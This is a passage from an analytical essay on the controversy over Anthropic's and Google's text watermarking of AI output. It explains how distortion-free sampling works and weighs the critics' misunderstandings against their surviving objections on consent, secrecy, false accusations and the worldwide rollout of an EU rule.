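Some people feared that watermarks would cause wrong sums and broken code. A reader joked under Aaronson's post that "2+2=4" would become "2+2=5". If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.999, one layer of the tournament lowers it to about 0.998 with the unluckiest marks and raises it to 0.999999 with the opposite marks. The average is still 0.999, so wrong sums are as rare as before. The same arithmetic applies to a closing bracket in a program.

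Fears about quoting and proofreading were partly mistaken. Gruber quotes the writer Jeff Gamet, who thought a single quotation from Anthropic's website might get his whole post flagged. By the earlier estimates for the Gumbel scheme, three marked sentences in a text of 1,000 tokens raise the chance of a positive result from 1% to between 2% and 4%. Gruber himself concludes that nobody could risk using Claude for proofreading again. That is fair for someone who asks Claude to improve a whole draft, but much too strong for someone who asks it only to correct commas.

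### How the mistakes arose

The companies' own wording causes much of the confusion. Anthropic's explanation first describes a model as "selecting the most sensible or likely" word. It introduces the random number a few sentences later, and a reader who has already accepted the first description will take the random number as a departure from it.

Anthropic also writes that the watermark's "nudge" wouldn't be applied after "2 + 2 =". In SynthID-Text, the same rule can run at every step, and it has almost no effect where one next word is nearly certain. Anthropic's wording makes this sound like a program that pushes the model towards certain words and switches off at certain points.

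The phrase "low-stakes choices" was similarly misleading. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* took it to mean that Anthropic's algorithm treats "grey" and "overcast" as totally interchangeable. But the sampling rule uses the model's probabilities, without assessing meaning or stakes. If Claude gave two dates similar probabilities, the watermark could affect which one appeared. Ordinary sampling would also pick one of the dates at random, so the watermark adds no errors on average. Still, anyone who read Anthropic's account would think that the system protects important words, although the method it describes has no such safeguard.

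Even Anthropic's help page encouraged the central mistake by promising that the watermark doesn't change a response. This implies that a response exists before the watermark is applied, and the defence of the method is that no such response exists. Tsai found another weakness in the promise. Google had tested whether people saw a difference in quality, while Anthropic claimed that there was no difference in meaning. Two answers with different words nearly always differ a little in meaning. Anthropic could have written that each possible answer is about as likely with the watermark as without it, averaged over keys. This is less comforting, but a writer couldn't refute it by showing that two synonyms differ in meaning.

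Google DeepMind says that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores", a description Daring Fireball quotes. This is true for a single step with a single key, but it leaves out that the adjustments cancel out on average over keys. Without that fact, the description could equally apply to a green list, and it spread in this form. Kaur told CNN's readers that AI systems "readjust the probability" of words and bias the model in favour of some of them. An earlier popular article, TRAILS's *How ChatGPT Could Embed a ‘Watermark’ in the Text It Generates*, had already told readers that ChatGPT "chooses a word with a high score", without mentioning chance at that point.

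James Padolsey's explainer for declaude, *How AI text watermarking works*, is very good, but it demonstrates the wrong scheme, a green list. Readers can roll dice for the next word, switch on a key that colours the options and watch the odds tilt towards green. A paragraph in brackets covers SynthID and Aaronson's scheme. It correctly explains that SynthID's tournament keeps every word's odds the same on average, but it has no demonstration. Gruber called the explainer the very best description of the technique, and Kaur also recommended it. This confusion between schemes will probably outlast the dispute, because coloured words are easier to draw than an average over secret keys.

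Some people who tried to correct misconceptions about watermarking made errors themselves. Erz, a scholar of text analysis, set out to correct them in *On AI Text Watermarking* (2026), and he also referred readers to Padolsey. He describes watermarking as nudging the probability of "sunny" over "warm". He also writes that if a text shows no statistical pattern, "we can be reasonably sure" that a person wrote it. The second error is more dangerous because a teacher might act on it.

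Shoshannah Tekofsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the name "watermark" puts people off because it reminds them of stock photographs with an ugly pattern printed across them. She suggests calling it a "secret". Mowshowitz doubts that any name would have avoided the problem. Kaur's history of the word shows that its original meaning fits text watermarks rather well. Papermakers pressed a bent wire into the wet pulp, so the design formed together with the sheet, much as a text watermark forms as the text is generated. But those marks were used to certify a product's quality, and later ones to protect its owner. An AI watermark raises doubts about whether the person who presents the text wrote it, so people have a reason to dislike it even when they understand it.

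Finally, many critics already distrusted Anthropic. Siegler complained that the company likes to claim moral superiority, and 404 Media brought up the books that Anthropic had scanned and destroyed. Tsai reports that by 24 August Gruber suspected the EU had little to do with the watermark, and that Anthropic and Google wanted to recognise their own text so as to keep it out of future training data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) lend this idea some support in *Position*, where they argue that providers gain little from text watermarks meant only to prevent misuse, and name dataset cleaning as a use that could make adoption more attractive. But a company with only that purpose would not have needed to announce the mark or let anyone else test for it, and Anthropic's timetable closely follows the law's deadlines. Anthropic may well want both to comply with the law and to filter its training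 data.

### Objections that survive a correct account

**Consent.** Lopp complained that no plan, even enterprise, lets customers turn the watermark off, and that Anthropic could add it to older models without saying so. Anthropic has largely dealt with the second complaint, since its help page now lists the models that carry the mark, but the first still holds. Lopp objects to having a mark on prose that is his own. He is happy for Anthropic to mark the code Claude writes for him, because he never claimed to have written it.

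Eleanor Berger, who answered the survey Mowshowitz cites, isn't worried about harm either. She refuses to accept that a service she pays for should alter its output for somebody else's purposes, and compares watermarking to the copy protection on films and games. Mowshowitz replies that copy protection makes a product worse while watermarking doesn't, but this doesn't address her objection to having the output altered without her permission.

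A better reply, at least inside the EU, is that a general opt-out would defeat the purpose of the duty, because the people most anxious to hide their use of AI would be the first to opt out. This argument is much weaker outside the EU. No comparable duty applies to a user in Canada who writes for Canadians, and OpenAI leaves the decision to its API customers.

**Secrecy.** Tsai dislikes having to hand a text to the provider and getting back an opaque result that nobody can verify. He also notes that Anthropic hasn't said which of the published trade-offs it chose. Both complaints hold even for someone who fully understands sampling. Anthropic could partly answer them by publishing its error rates and settings, but it hasn't done so.

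**Suspicion of honest users.** The Reddit user whom Kaur quotes imagined an employer finding a watermark in a résumé and a supervisor finding one in a dissertation. Daniel Susser, a philosopher at Cornell, told her that people are often unsure whether they are allowed to use AI, since some industries press their staff to use it and others discourage it. A tool that exposes them then feels like a threat even if they have done nothing wrong. Padolsey, whose criticism of the law Gruber quotes, thinks AI tools attract suspicion only because they have become capable. Nobody distrusts a sum because it was done on a calculator. That comparison works for an office memo but not for a student's essay, since schools ban calculators when testing whether a child can add.

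The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) predicts that people will take a very long time to agree on the differences between human and machine-assisted work, and will make many errors along the way. This is probably the most serious practical objection, because if a detector becomes available before people agree on what counts as misuse, they will use it to accuse writers of breaking rules the writers had no chance to learn.

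Goedecke thinks the watermark will change less than either side expects, because a reader suspicious enough to use Anthropic's detector could already have pasted the text into Pangram. If that is right, the watermark adds little to either the danger for honest users or the benefit.

Susser and the historian Gili Vidan propose using watermarks to measure how much of the text in circulation comes from AI without accusing anyone, much as health officials test waste water for a virus without finding out who is ill. The estimate equals the share of texts that test positive minus the false positive rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. If 8.9% of articles test positive, with 80% detection and 1% false positives, the estimate is 7.9/79, or 10%. Editing lowers the detection rate by an unknown amount, so the estimate would be too low, but a trend over several years could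 still be informative.

**A European law as the world's default.** United Nations University points out that Anthropic is choosing to mark text outside the EU, where the law doesn't require it. Siegler thinks a company of that size should make the effort to limit the mark to the EU, and Gruber finds it hard to believe that Anthropic can't. OpenAI's regional launch in October supports them by showing that a large provider can restrict a watermark by location. It doesn't show that the restriction works well, since users can copy text and send it across borders.

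Gruber also asks what would happen if another large market made it illegal to mark text secretly. A company with one setting for the whole world couldn't obey both laws. Mowshowitz thinks the watermark itself is fine, but he takes seriously the related worry that the EU or another government might one day demand ideological limits on what models write. He predicts that the leading American companies would refuse to apply such limits worldwide and would at least threaten to withdraw from the region.

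**The view of writing.** Jeff Jarvis, a journalism scholar, accused Anthropic of declaring "words fungible, language random, choice meaningless". 404 Media, which quotes him, compares two answers from Google's study. One uses "respiratory failure" where the other uses "cessation of breathing", and no reader could say why. A human author might not know why they chose a word either, but could describe the intended audience, or a teacher who used to say it.

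This argument against watermarks fails because an unmarked model has no such reasons either. The article's author realizes this while writing it and concedes that the real quarrel is with AI-generated text altogether. The complaint about tone is still fair. Anthropic told people who choose words for a living that the difference between "grey" and "overcast" usually doesn't matter much to the reader. It could have said that Claude was undecided between the two words, which would have been more accurate and wouldn't have insulted anyone.

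### The case made by the defenders

Mowshowitz attributes most of the anger to what he calls "Anthropic Derangement Syndrome", in which people use any excuse to attack the company. His main evidence is that Google did the same thing and nobody minded. Siegler offers other explanations for Google's easier reception. He suspects that fewer people use Gemini for writing, and he recalls that Google presented SynthID mainly as a mark for images, video and audio. Google also launched its watermark about two years before Anthropic and OpenAI did, and the three companies differed in how widely they applied the mark and how they explained it, so comparing the reactions can't show how much Anthropic's reputation mattered. Distrust clearly played a part, but the objection that users can't opt out is still accurate.

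He is more convincing about the mathematics. He argues that most people don't know a model's output is random, and that it is reasonable to expect a watermark to make the text worse. The proof that it needn't seems like a trick until you understand it. He quotes one critic who tested an objection to the watermark, found that the objection was wrong and publicly deleted it.

The defenders' harshest charge, that critics only want to cheat, doesn't fit the best-known critics. Bernoff wrote on 13 August that anyone who objects is really asking to pass off AI text without saying so. One of Aaronson's readers guessed that 80% of people who use language models want to get away with plagiarism, but gave no evidence for the figure. Another suspected Gruber of hiding his own use of AI. Gruber had written on 11 August that he had never used Claude for anything. Lopp uses it openly, and 404 Media's author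 dislikes all AI prose.

It surely fits some of the others. But someone with a bad motive can still make a good argument, and people can have decent reasons for not wanting a watermark to reveal how they worked. Bernoff maintains that a real writer never needs to hide the writing process, but he lists ghostwriting among the things people remain free to do with AI, and a ghostwriter's job is to stay hidden. He is also wrong that removing the mark means rewriting everything, because it is usually enough to have the text paraphrased by a model that doesn't watermark its output.

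Mowshowitz called his essay *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good*. The mark is nearly free in money terms, since it uses no extra tokens and Anthropic reports a negligible effect on speed. It also doesn't reduce the quality of a single answer, on average over keys. But Google's paper on SynthID-Text, in a passage that one of Tsai's readers quotes, reports "some reduction to inter-response diversity" in the version Google tested. Someone who asks for the same advertising slogan fifty times may therefore get more near-duplicates. The results on refusals and factual errors described earlier also leave open whether a particular key does harm.

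Tsai thinks the defence relies on models staying imprecise, and he expects companies to choose the watermark if it ever conflicts with quality. With a distortion-free scheme, a model that gave the best word a higher probability would print it more often, and the watermark would grow weaker. The conflict would come earlier, when a provider decides how much probability its model should give the best word. A company that needs a detectable watermark has some reason to keep that probability lower. There is no sign that any company has done this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

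The largest harms are social, and Mowshowitz's discussion of them relies on a detector that most people can't use. He writes that the only practical effect will be a service that tells people whether a text came from Claude, and he advises nervous writers to check their drafts with it first. A freelancer worried about a false accusation can't take that advice while Anthropic's detector is in private preview. He also says Google has a public detector, but Google has never offered one for text.

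### Two separate questions

Whether a watermark harms the text is a question about sampling, while whether a company should apply one to everybody is a question about policy, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the other. Gruber misunderstood the mechanism, but his question about two governments with opposite laws has no good answer so far. Moon, in *A Digital Scarlet Letter*, accepts everything that Anthropic says about hidden characters, cost and tracing. "I believe them," he writes. "That is what worries me." He objects to branding people with a letter that doesn't show what they did, and explaining the sampling doesn't answer that objection. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who explains the sampling correctly, also questions the worldwide rollout.

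Aaronson knows more about the mechanism than any of them, but he welcomed Anthropic's watermark partly because he believed anyone would be able to test for it. In the same post, he called Google's watermark of limited use to his academic colleagues because Google restricts who may detect it. Anthropic has since restricted who may detect its own watermark too.

Steve Hargadon, by contrast, describes the mark loosely but accepts it. *Go Ahead and Watermark* (Hargadon, 2026) calls it "a subtle bias in word choice", the description that misled so many critics. He uses AI openly, doesn't mind who finds out, and compares AI to a camera that sets the exposure while he decides what to point it at. He would let Anthropic mark everything, provided people remember that the mark can show that someone used a tool but not whether anyone was thinking.
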